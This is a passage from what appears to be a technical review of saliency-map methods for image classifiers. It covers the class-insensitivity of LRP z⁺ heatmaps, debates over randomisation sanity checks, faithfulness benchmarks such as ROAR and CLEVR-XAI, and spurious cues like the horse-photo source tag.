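The 2018 tests did not include deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and colleagues tested it in 2020 and found both that it failed and a mathematical reason why. To pass relevance down a layer, the z⁺ rule (which shares relevance in proportion to positive contributions) multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix. Each column contains the shares of one upper neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. These shares depend on the image and the weights, while the class that the user wants explained determines only the relevances at the top layer.

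Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other neuron in the layer below. The matrix is then [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]] at every step. The explanation of "cat" starts with all relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and the explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second, (0, 1).

| Steps down | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Difference in first entry |
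|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 |
| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) | 0.00032 |

Every step divides the difference by five. After about eleven steps, it is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

Conservation doesn't help a user tell the heatmaps for two classes apart. If the cat score is 8 and the dog score is 5, the heatmaps after five steps are roughly (4, 4) and (2.5, 2.5). Each adds up to the correct score, but software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which makes these two look the same.

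Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. The product of matrices without negative entries approaches a rank-1 matrix as more of them are multiplied, meaning that every column becomes a multiple of the same column. A rank-1 matrix turns any starting relevances into the same pattern, and only the scale can differ. The top layers, which distinguish cat from dog, therefore lose their influence on where the heatmap is bright. The proof tracks the angles between the columns. Adding columns with positive weights gives a column whose direction lies between theirs, so each multiplication can only narrow the range of directions.

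The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two columns without negative entries are at right angles when their upper neurons pass relevance to entirely separate sets of lower neurons. Fully connected layers satisfy these conditions. In convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from a small patch, relevance blends quickly among the feature maps at one location but more slowly across the image.

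A real network also has a limited number of layers, and the theorem doesn't establish how close to rank 1 the product of their matrices gets. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, simplifying each convolution to a single location. Chains of matrices without negative entries converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

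Negative shares can prevent the blending. With the matrix [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]], each neuron still passes on exactly what it received, but the difference between "cat" and "dog" doubles at every step. After five steps, the relevance for "cat" is (16.5, −15.5). The total is still 1, but such large opposing values may be part of why heatmaps from signed rules look noisy.

### A Persian cat and a King Charles Spaniel

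Sixt and colleagues then measured the effect in three trained classifiers, using 200 images for each. One was a six-layer network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The other two were VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet.

For one photograph, VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were computed with the z⁺ rule and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The difference between them had an L1 norm (the sum of the absolute differences) of 0.000371. Across the whole sample, the structural similarity (SSIM) between heatmaps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen class was very close to 1 for the methods that should converge according to the theory, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Randomising the weights separated the methods into the same two groups, and some heatmaps stayed similar even when convolutional layers were random.

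In a third experiment, Sixt and colleagues varied the starting relevances instead of the class or the weights. They put random relevances into an upper layer, propagated them down, and checked whether different starts ended in the same pattern. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are positive multiples of each other. For the z⁺ rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, despite its negative part. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisier.

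Gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients and Grad-CAM avoid this problem, as do methods that only alter the input, such as occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Among the methods with a modified backward rule, only DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, passed. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate lists, but relevance that travels back through a negative weight changes sign and moves to the other list. To check that this mixing was why DeepLIFT passed, Sixt and colleagues removed it, and the altered method converged like the others.

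Sixt and colleagues suggest reasons why hardly anyone had identified the cause earlier. Nobody knows what the correct heatmap would be, so it is easy to blame a strange one on the network. The usual test images also contain one kind of object, and users mostly ask about the predicted class. A heatmap that marks the only animal in the picture looks right even if it would mark the same animal for "boat". This may do little harm for some tasks. They mention Alzheimer's disease, which affects the whole brain and can be predicted from simple local features.

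*Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) also describes LRP heatmaps as specific to the image but independent of the class. Critics of heatmaps more generally have raised the same problem. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a well-known example by Rudin and colleagues in which one photograph has very similar heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

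Similar heatmaps can be correct, since two classes, such as two breeds of dog, may share most of their evidence. Perotti and colleagues train classifiers with labels that record how closely the classes are related, partly to make the similarity between heatmaps reflect those relationships. But the rank-1 result applies whether or not the classes are related, even to a husky and a flute, which share no such evidence.

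### The reply from the method's developers

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is a reply co-written by the developers of deep Taylor decomposition. It starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in tests that randomise the weights, but both clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in occlusion tests, which blur the highest-scoring patches and record how far the prediction falls. Binder and colleagues observed this on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks. They argue that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods, for two main reasons.

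One reason is that noise gets the best score. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a patch in the two heatmaps, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is 1 for identical patches and about 0.005 for unrelated ones. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh random dots each time would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the weights. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, nothing scores better than zero covariance, and they show the same for rank correlation and squared error. Gradients of deep rectifier networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from the noise itself.

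The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, the layers above can't respond to it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the water blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that the outline of a fish stayed relevant while a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant.

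Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence when the weights above them are random. Suppose two groups of neurons of equal size feed into another neuron through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 3%, according to a theorem in the reply. So heatmaps are likely to keep some of their structure even if the method takes every weight into account.

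Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, retain even more information when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the originals. The heatmap for the correct class barely changed, and a large change would have been wrong because the scores were still similar.

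*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) also gives evidence that some similarity is normal. After a network's last layer was randomly re-initialised, the rank correlation between old and new attributions was 0.30 for both the gradient and integrated gradients. Leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time and recomputes the output, had the highest correlation, 0.49. Yet this method must depend on the weights, because it uses only the network's outputs.

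### What the reply leaves open

Binder and colleagues make a good case against ranking attribution methods by how much their heatmaps change. A method with an SSIM of 0.4 isn't necessarily better than one with 0.6. They still accept the test as a pass-or-fail check, in which changing the network enough to affect its predictions should have some effect on the heatmap.

The reply does not address the class-insensitivity of the pure z⁺ rule. Its example heatmaps explain only the correct class and come from mixtures of rules that let some negative relevance through. No experiment in the reply keeps the weights fixed and computes a heatmap for a second class.

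Their arguments also explain little of the cat and spaniel result. Noise can make an SSIM misleadingly low, so it doesn't explain why the z⁺ heatmaps for two classes had an SSIM close to 1. The heatmaps do share some blank areas, because a pixel that the trained lower layers don't respond to is irrelevant to every class. But elsewhere, the weight of a cat's ears relative to a spaniel's should differ between the classes. The experiment with random relevances avoids both objections, because it leaves the network intact and doesn't use SSIM.

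A method can do well on occlusion tests even if its heatmaps don't depend on the class being explained. If a photograph contains one object, a heatmap that marks whatever the lower layers respond to will often cover that object, so blurring the marked patches lowers the score of the correct class. To expose the problem, a test would have to compute a heatmap for a second object in the same photograph and check whether blurring the marked patches lowers that object's score in particular.

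### Mixed rules and contrastive heatmaps

Before and after this exchange, developers tried to make LRP more sensitive to the class. One approach uses different rules at different depths. The version that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended as best practice in 2020, described in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), applies the basic rule, with positive and negative contributions, in the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Other mixtures are in use. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), for instance, uses a scheme much like the one Samek and colleagues recommend for typical image classifiers.

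Sixt and colleagues tested the mixture of the basic and αβ rules, with α set to 1 and to 2, and found that it partly fixed the problem. In VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, the heatmaps did change when the weights were random. The relevances that reach the convolutional layers also differ between classes, so one class can brighten the left of the image and another the right. But the relevances start to converge again in the convolutional layers, and the details within each region stay nearly the same. A user could learn from such a heatmap roughly where the evidence for "cat" lies, but shouldn't read much into whether it highlights the whiskers or the fur.

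The mixture helped less in ResNet-50, which averages each feature map over the whole image before its single fully connected layer. The backward pass gives every location in the last convolutional layer the same list of relevances. That layer is only 7 × 7 cells, so a few convolutions can blend relevance across most of the image.

Another approach subtracts one heatmap from another. Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed contrastive LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They construct a virtual class that stands for the opposite of the target, compute a heatmap for each, and keep what the target has in excess. In one version, the opposite consists of all the other classes:

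contrastive heatmap = max(0, heatmap for the class − heatmap for all other classes)

Both heatmaps are first rescaled to the same total. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the "dog" relevances after five steps from those for "cat" leaves (0.00032, 0). A display that stretches this to full brightness shows (1, 0), which looks perfectly class-specific. The difference is real but small, and in a deeper network rounding errors could exceed it. Sixt and colleagues conclude that the subtraction does not prevent the convergence. They say the same of a contrastive version of Excitation Backpropagation (the z⁺ rule in all layers). That version introduces negative values only at the final layer, so a few more fully connected layers would remove the class differences again.

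Subtraction also changes what the heatmap explains. A contrastive heatmap shows why the network favoured "cat" over the alternatives, so evidence that the classes share, such as fur, cancels out. It can also highlight the wrong input. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) describes a small network in which penalties from two other classes reduce the relevance of the right neuron to zero, so the relevance goes to the wrong input.

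### Revised randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) describes a revision of the test by Yona and Greenfeld, who combine several objects or parts of objects in one image. The features that matter for a class then lie in a known part of the image, so a trained and a random network should give visibly different heatmaps. Guided backpropagation passes this version, so its earlier failure may be partly due to photographs in which the object fills most of the frame, leaving the heatmap little room to change.

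Padmanabhan and colleagues applied the original test to three object detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as naming them. They tested two versions of guided backpropagation and two of integrated gradients on 15 images, scoring the heatmaps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the method behaved like an edge detector. All four methods scored 7 for EfficientDet-D0 and 5 for SSD, an older detector. For Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of integrated gradients scored 5. The researchers conclude that the outcome depends more on the model than on the method.

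The sample is small and the scoring subjective, but one of their explanations is easy to verify from the formulas. EfficientDet-D0 has no rectifiers, so guided backpropagation has nowhere to remove negative values and reduces to the plain gradient. Passing the test on one network is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass on another. SSIM also overstated similarity, the opposite of its error with noise. Faster R-CNN's heatmaps developed a checkerboard pattern as the weights became random, and SSIM rated them as similar largely because the grids matched.

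Researchers still use the original test as a basic check. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applies it to a new attribution method on ResNet-18 and reports that the correlation with the original heatmap falls as more layers are randomized. This shows that the method depends on the weights, but given the objections of Binder and colleagues, the size of the fall doesn't measure the method's quality.

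### Input information instead of scores

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that guided backpropagation, LRP with the z⁺ rule and deep Taylor decomposition show which information from the input the network uses. On this view, the heatmap is a filtered copy of the image, and a pixel's brightness is not its share of the class score.

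The argument starts with a network that has one hidden layer and random weights. A rectifier neuron is active only if its weights match the image more than they oppose it. The plain gradient adds up the active neurons' weights with positive and negative signs, so they largely cancel. A backward rule that filters out the negative terms adds up only weights that point partly in the image's direction. If there are enough neurons and their weights are spread evenly over all directions, the sum is approximately the image. In deeper networks, each layer that uses such a rule improves the match in the layer below. This process also works with random weights, so the heatmap still resembles the image when the trained weights are replaced with random ones.

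In VGG-16, the heatmaps matched the image more closely as Zheng and colleagues applied the filtered rules to more layers, and the match was closer with random weights than with trained ones. The trained network's heatmaps lost leaves and branches in the background but kept the edges of a bird. So training affects these heatmaps by changing what the network filters out.

Zheng and colleagues also claim that experiments favour their account over the two earlier ones. To challenge Sixt and colleagues' account, they removed most of the upper weights instead of randomising them, keeping for example only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The heatmaps then lost much of their content, although the rank-1 theory, as they read it, predicts no change. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the theorem excludes columns of zeros and pairs of columns with no overlap, and a layer with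 nearly all its weights removed can come close to either case.

To challenge Binder and colleagues' explanation, they propagated relevance back from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the weakest 10% of the nonzero ones. The two heatmaps differed when propagation started in a low layer but were the same when it started in a high one, so strong activations can't be the whole explanation. But for the z⁺ rule, this result also follows from the rank-1 theorem, because after enough layers any starting relevances lead to the same pattern. The new account has a clearer advantage for guided backpropagation, which the theorem, being about non-negative matrices, doesn't cover.

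If such a heatmap is a filtered copy of the image, feeding it back into the network can show whether it contains enough information for the decision. Zheng and colleagues did this with guided backpropagation and a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92.47% accuracy. The images fell into two groups, those for which the evidence for the decision stayed close to its original level and those for which it changed a great deal. The network's answers were more often correct for the first group.

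This reading makes the matching cat and spaniel heatmaps less surprising, since both classes use the same lower layers. But it also means that the heatmaps miss much of Montavon and colleagues' aim for deep Taylor decomposition, which was to divide the score for one class among the pixels. To find out what in the photograph counted towards "cat" and not towards "spaniel", a user needs a method that produces different heatmaps for the two classes, and can check whether a method does so by requesting both.

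## How is the faithfulness of a heatmap tested?

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the network computed. Nobody has the true explanation of a trained network's output, so a heatmap can't be checked against it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which pixels mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Randomising the weights shows whether a heatmap depends on the network at all, but not whether it marks the right pixels. Researchers therefore use a substitute for the true explanation, such as the effect of removing the marked pixels, an outline of the object, or artificial pictures whose makers know which part matters.

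### Removing the highest-ranked regions

If a heatmap ranks the regions of an image correctly, removing the top ones should lower the class score quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a test called region perturbation. They divide the image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and order them by the heatmap. Then they fill the highest-ranked region with random colours, record the score, and go on to the next region. The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in score over all steps:

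AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images.

Suppose an image has a score of 10 and three regions whose removal lowers it by 4, 2 and 1. Removing them in that order gives scores of 10, 6, 4 and 3. The drops from the original score are 0, 4, 6 and 7, which average to an AOPC of 4.25. The reverse order also ends at 3, but its drops are 0, 1, 3 and 7, so its AOPC is only 2.75. Since only the order matters, a heatmap with attributions of 100, 2 and 1 would get the same AOPC as one with 4, 2 and 1. The test therefore doesn't check whether the sizes of the attributions are right.

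Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three photo collections and replaced 100 regions of each image, or 15.7% of its area. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution, an older backward method related to guided backpropagation, came second, and sensitivity analysis did worst. The LRP heatmaps came from the ε rule and the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = −1 (written β = 1 in the notation of the later papers), so the result doesn't cover the z⁺ rule of deep Taylor decomposition.

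They also compared file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap marks the relevant regions and little else. LRP's heatmaps averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes as JPEG files, compared with 18 to 20 for deconvolution and 22 to 25 for sensitivity analysis. File size is a weak criterion on its own, because a heatmap with the same plain blob in the middle of every image would be even smaller.

The main objection to region perturbation is that a photograph with patches of random colour looks like nothing in the training data, so the score may drop because the image has become strange, whether or not the network relied on the patch. One result from Samek and colleagues shows how much familiarity can matter. They used the same scene classifier on two collections of ordinary photographs. On the collection it was trained for, sensitivity heatmaps at first did clearly better than a random order of regions, but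 on the other collection they did worse than random. Samek and colleagues think this is because the second collection lies further from the training data.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) point out in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that a brute-force search for the most damaging order in which to replace regions would produce a valid explanation, closely related to occlusion. Region perturbation in effect measures how closely a method that needs less computation matches the result of that search. The gradient was never meant to predict the effect of replacing a whole region, so a low AOPC does not prove that it describes small changes badly.

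### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed is due to the altered images being unfamiliar to the network. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed for the task had survived, and most of the original drop came from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on.

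Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), builds the retraining in:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmaps.

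Hooker and colleagues applied this to 18 versions of attribution methods on three photo collections and trained five networks for every setting. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of pixels, on every collection and at every level of removal, and no better than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, was still worse than random. But two variants of it did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients, and the other, VarGrad, uses the variance of the gradients across the copies.

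To justify the retraining, Hooker and colleagues created an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the class. They then used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features on top. Accuracy soon fell when they removed features in this order without retraining the model, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

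An auditor might read this example differently. The data formula adds the same noise, in different strengths, to all 16 features, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones as suppressors, like the wall pixel. If the original model did this, it depended on those features, and the quick drop without retraining correctly reflected that dependence.

The standard objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative for the original network too. However, little follows if accuracy stays the same. Suppose two pixels always have equal values and the original network uses only the first. A faithful heatmap marks only the first pixel. When that pixel is removed, a new network learns to use the second, so accuracy doesn't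 change and the faithful heatmap fails the test. A heatmap that marks both pixels passes, although it misdescribes the original network.

Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop sharply once a whole set of redundant pixels is removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal. Such a drop reveals the redundancy, but not which of the pixels the original network used. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method identifies the dataset's key features.

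### Why blurred heatmaps do well

ROAR also favours certain shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they revised for a 2026 workshop, compared two ways of erasing part of an image without using any network. One erases scattered random pixels and the other erases a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies of the retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs:

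| Share of the image erased | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so scattered gaps reduce a network's accuracy less than one large hole does. A rectangle therefore scores much better on ROAR than scattered pixels, even though neither pattern depends on the network.

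Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet a standard Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three image collections, nine kinds of heatmap and three levels of removal. Replacing each value with the highest one nearby, which also smooths a heatmap, improved the result in 74. In ROAD, a later variant of ROAR designed to reduce some of its other faults, the blur improved the result in 78 comparisons and the other smoothing method in 76. These counts cover only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. Results for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

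The pattern also held for unblurred heatmaps. A linear fit of ROAR accuracy against the roughness of each method's heatmaps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

A small example in their paper shows how a heatmap can lose all information about the network and still get a better ROAR result. In the example, the class depends only on the first of two pixels, and the heatmap correctly reports which pixel a given network relies on. For some networks this is the second pixel, and removing it leaves the class easy to predict from the first. A heatmap that always ranks the first pixel highest does not depend on the network at all, but its ROAR result is better because the pixel removed is always the one that determines the class.

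These findings make the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad harder to interpret, because Hooker and colleagues observed that both seemed to remove whole objects where other methods removed scattered pixels. The same effect may have appeared earlier, in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's new method, but that the two performed about equally well after the new method was smoothed.

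The shape of the removed area can also cause an error in the other direction. If a heatmap marks exactly the bird, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network may recognise the species from the hole. ROAD's developers had identified this leak. Song and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they recommend reporting the heatmaps' roughness alongside the result.

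### Comparing a heatmap with an outline

Location tests measure how well a heatmap agrees with an outline of the object, drawn by someone such as an annotator for a photograph or a radiologist for a scan. They leave both the image and the network unchanged. A common measure, intersection over union, divides the area that the heatmap and the outlined region share by the area that at least one of them covers. In the pointing game, the heatmap passes if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

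Both measures can mislead even when the classifier relies only on the object. If the object covers 100 pixels and the network uses 40 of them, a heatmap that marks exactly those 40 has an intersection over union of 0.4. The pointing game can instead score a poor heatmap too highly. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which pointing at the centre of every photograph did well, because photographers tend to put the object there.

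A more basic problem is that the classifier may use the background. Arras and colleagues mention classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and labelled a green hillside without animals as a "herd of sheep". A faithful heatmap for the hillside has to mark the grass. Empty space can also be evidence. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3, which differs from an 8 by the missing strokes on its left, so a heatmap that marked only the ink would leave out part of the reason for classifying it as a 3.

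A low score in a location test can therefore mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the classifier relied on other parts of the image. This is also true when the test uses a radiologist's outline of diseased tissue, because a sound model may also rely on healthy tissue. A high score is easier to interpret only if there is separate evidence that the classifier relies on the object, since a method that marks whatever stands out in a picture will often mark the object too.

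### Pictures with a known answer

Arras and colleagues tried to supply that evidence with CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The program that generates the scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve comparing or counting several.

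The test uses two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. For example, suppose a picture has four pixels with relevances 6, 1, 2 and 1, and the first two are the object. The mass accuracy is 7/10 = 0.7. The two highest-ranked pixels are the first and the third, and only the first is on the object, so the rank accuracy is 1/2 = 0.5.

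The network was a relation network, a type designed for questions about how objects relate, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. On the questions it got right, LRP had the highest average mass accuracy, 0.85. LRP did best with the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers and the z^B rule at the pixels, the combination originally used in deep Taylor decomposition. Integrated gradients reached 0.71, SmoothGrad 0.60, guided backpropagation 0.58 and the plain gradient 0.49. Grad-CAM and deconvolution did worst.

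The test assumes that the network usually relies on the target object. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour only, because an object's colour is visible nowhere else. The results of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02. This supports the assumption, but it doesn't rule out that some other part of the scene mattered for a particular question.

The numbers are a less reliable measure of what an ordinary user would get. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the same outlines they then used to judge it, which a user without outlines cannot do. The choice mattered greatly for integrated gradients, which reached only 0.27 with a black baseline. They also tried ten ways of merging the three colour channels into one value per pixel, and the ones that gave the highest mass accuracy squared the relevances. Squaring gives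 more weight to the strongest pixels, so in the four-pixel example it raises the mass accuracy from 0.7 to 37/42, or about 0.88, without changing the explanation. The 0.85 for LRP therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the classifier's score came from the object.

### The right object for the wrong answer

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that the z⁺ rule's heatmaps hardly depend on a network's later layers. The rule's success on CLEVR-XAI seemed to contradict this, since its heatmaps picked out the cyan sphere for one question and the red cube for another. In the 2022 version of their paper, Arras and colleagues suggested that the weak dependence on later layers might become a serious problem only in networks with very many layers.

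Sixt and Landgraf checked this by training their own relation network on CLEVR. It reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues had reported. They then computed 1,000 z⁺ heatmaps for the correct answers and compared them with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" in place of "sphere", and with heatmaps for the original correct answer with a different question.

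The heatmaps highlighted different regions when the question changed, but looked the same when only the answer changed. After rescaling the heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, Sixt and Landgraf found that a new question produced about ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1 as a wrong answer did. The average differences were small in both cases.

This happens because the question enters the network well before the layers that separate "cube" from "sphere". Convolutional layers first turn the picture into a grid of 8 × 8 cells. The network forms every possible pair of cells, 4,096 in all, and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. Several layers process each pair, the network adds up the results, and three final layers turn the sum into scores for the answers.

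During training, the encodings of questions and picture cells adapt to each other, so pairs that match the question produce stronger activations. The z⁺ rule divides relevance in proportion to such contributions. If a matching pair contributes 9 to a neuron's sum and another pair contributes 1, the matching pair receives 90% of that neuron's relevance, whether the relevance started at "sphere" or at "cube". A question about the other object might change the contributions to 1 and 9, which would move the bright spot. The question therefore affects the heatmap through the activations, even if the choice of answer has almost no effect on it.

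Both findings can therefore be correct. The outlines show that the z⁺ heatmaps highlight the object the question is about, but the replication shows that they don't explain why the network preferred one answer to another. CLEVR-XAI could not have revealed this, because it uses heatmaps only for the predicted answer.

Some similarity between LRP's heatmaps for "cube" and "sphere" is to be expected, because the evidence for both should lie on the same object. Arras and colleagues argue that an ordinary image classifier detects the same features whatever the class and weighs them differently only near the output, so they consider class-specific heatmaps a somewhat overstated goal. But the class score depends on those final weights. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained the last layers for a new task, the z⁺ heatmaps would stay the same and could not explain the new model.

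### Birds with removable parts

CLEVR-XAI relies on the assumption that the network uses the target object. *FunnyBirds* (2023) provides a way to measure what a network uses, with 50,500 artificial images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The designers can remove a part from the scene, record how the class score changes, and compare that change with the attribution the part received. Removing a part this way leaves no patch of random colour in the image, and it never produces a valid bird of another species, because every complete bird has all five parts.

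The designers chose parts because they assume that people think in concepts rather than pixels. As a result, the test does not measure how a heatmap distributes relevance within a part such as a wing. Redundant parts, such as a beak and a tail that each suffice to identify a species, are also a problem, as they are for occlusion.

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses even simpler data, based on logic gates. Simpler data make the right answer more certain, but they are also less like the photographs or scans that a user wants explained.

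### Do the tests agree?

The table compares three of these tests. The first, the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, uses blurred patches, which keep the image closer to a natural photograph than random colours do.

| Method | Blurring the top patches (Binder and colleagues) | ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | Mass accuracy on CLEVR-XAI (Arras and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | weaker | worse than random | 0.49 |
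| Integrated gradients | weaker | worse than random | 0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation | stronger | worse than random | 0.58 |
| LRP | stronger | not tested | 0.85 |
| VarGrad | not tested | far better than random | 0.58 |

Guided backpropagation outperforms both gradient methods in the blurring test but not in ROAR. VarGrad is among the best methods in ROAR but only matches guided backpropagation on CLEVR-XAI. Grad-CAM was one of the better methods in the 2021 ROAR test on CIFAR-10 but one of the two worst on CLEVR-XAI.

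Differences in the networks, images and settings account for some of this disagreement between tests. For instance, Hooker and colleagues used integrated gradients with a black baseline, while the 0.71 on CLEVR-XAI comes from an average-colour baseline. But the ranking can change even within one test. On CLEVR-XAI questions about large objects, the plain gradient's mass accuracy rises from 0.49 to 0.82, above integrated gradients at 0.80 and guided backpropagation at 0.76.

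The choice of the best metric was still contentious in 2026, according to Song and colleagues, who cite a 2025 framework for estimating how inconsistent the metrics are. Calling one method "the most faithful" therefore means little without specifying the test, the network and the settings. Someone who has to explain one classifier can learn more from a removal test on that classifier than from a published ranking, provided that the test includes a random removal order for comparison and is repeated for a second class. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether a method that does well on such a test also helps people.

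## Can heatmaps reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong cue?

A spurious cue is a feature that goes with a class in the training data but isn't part of what the class means, such as a watermark on pictures of horses. A classifier that relies on it can still do well on test images, because these usually come from the same collection and contain the cue too. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. A heatmap can help expose the cue even if its values are inexact, because it only has to draw someone's attention to a place that shouldn't matter. That person can then edit the image there and see whether the output changes.

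### The source tag on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. It compares a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy on classes such as "horse" and "car" in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes.

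LRP heatmaps of the horse photographs showed a difference between the classifiers that the accuracy figures did not. The deep network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. The researchers then looked through the collection and found that about a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, which was distinctive of this class and which nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

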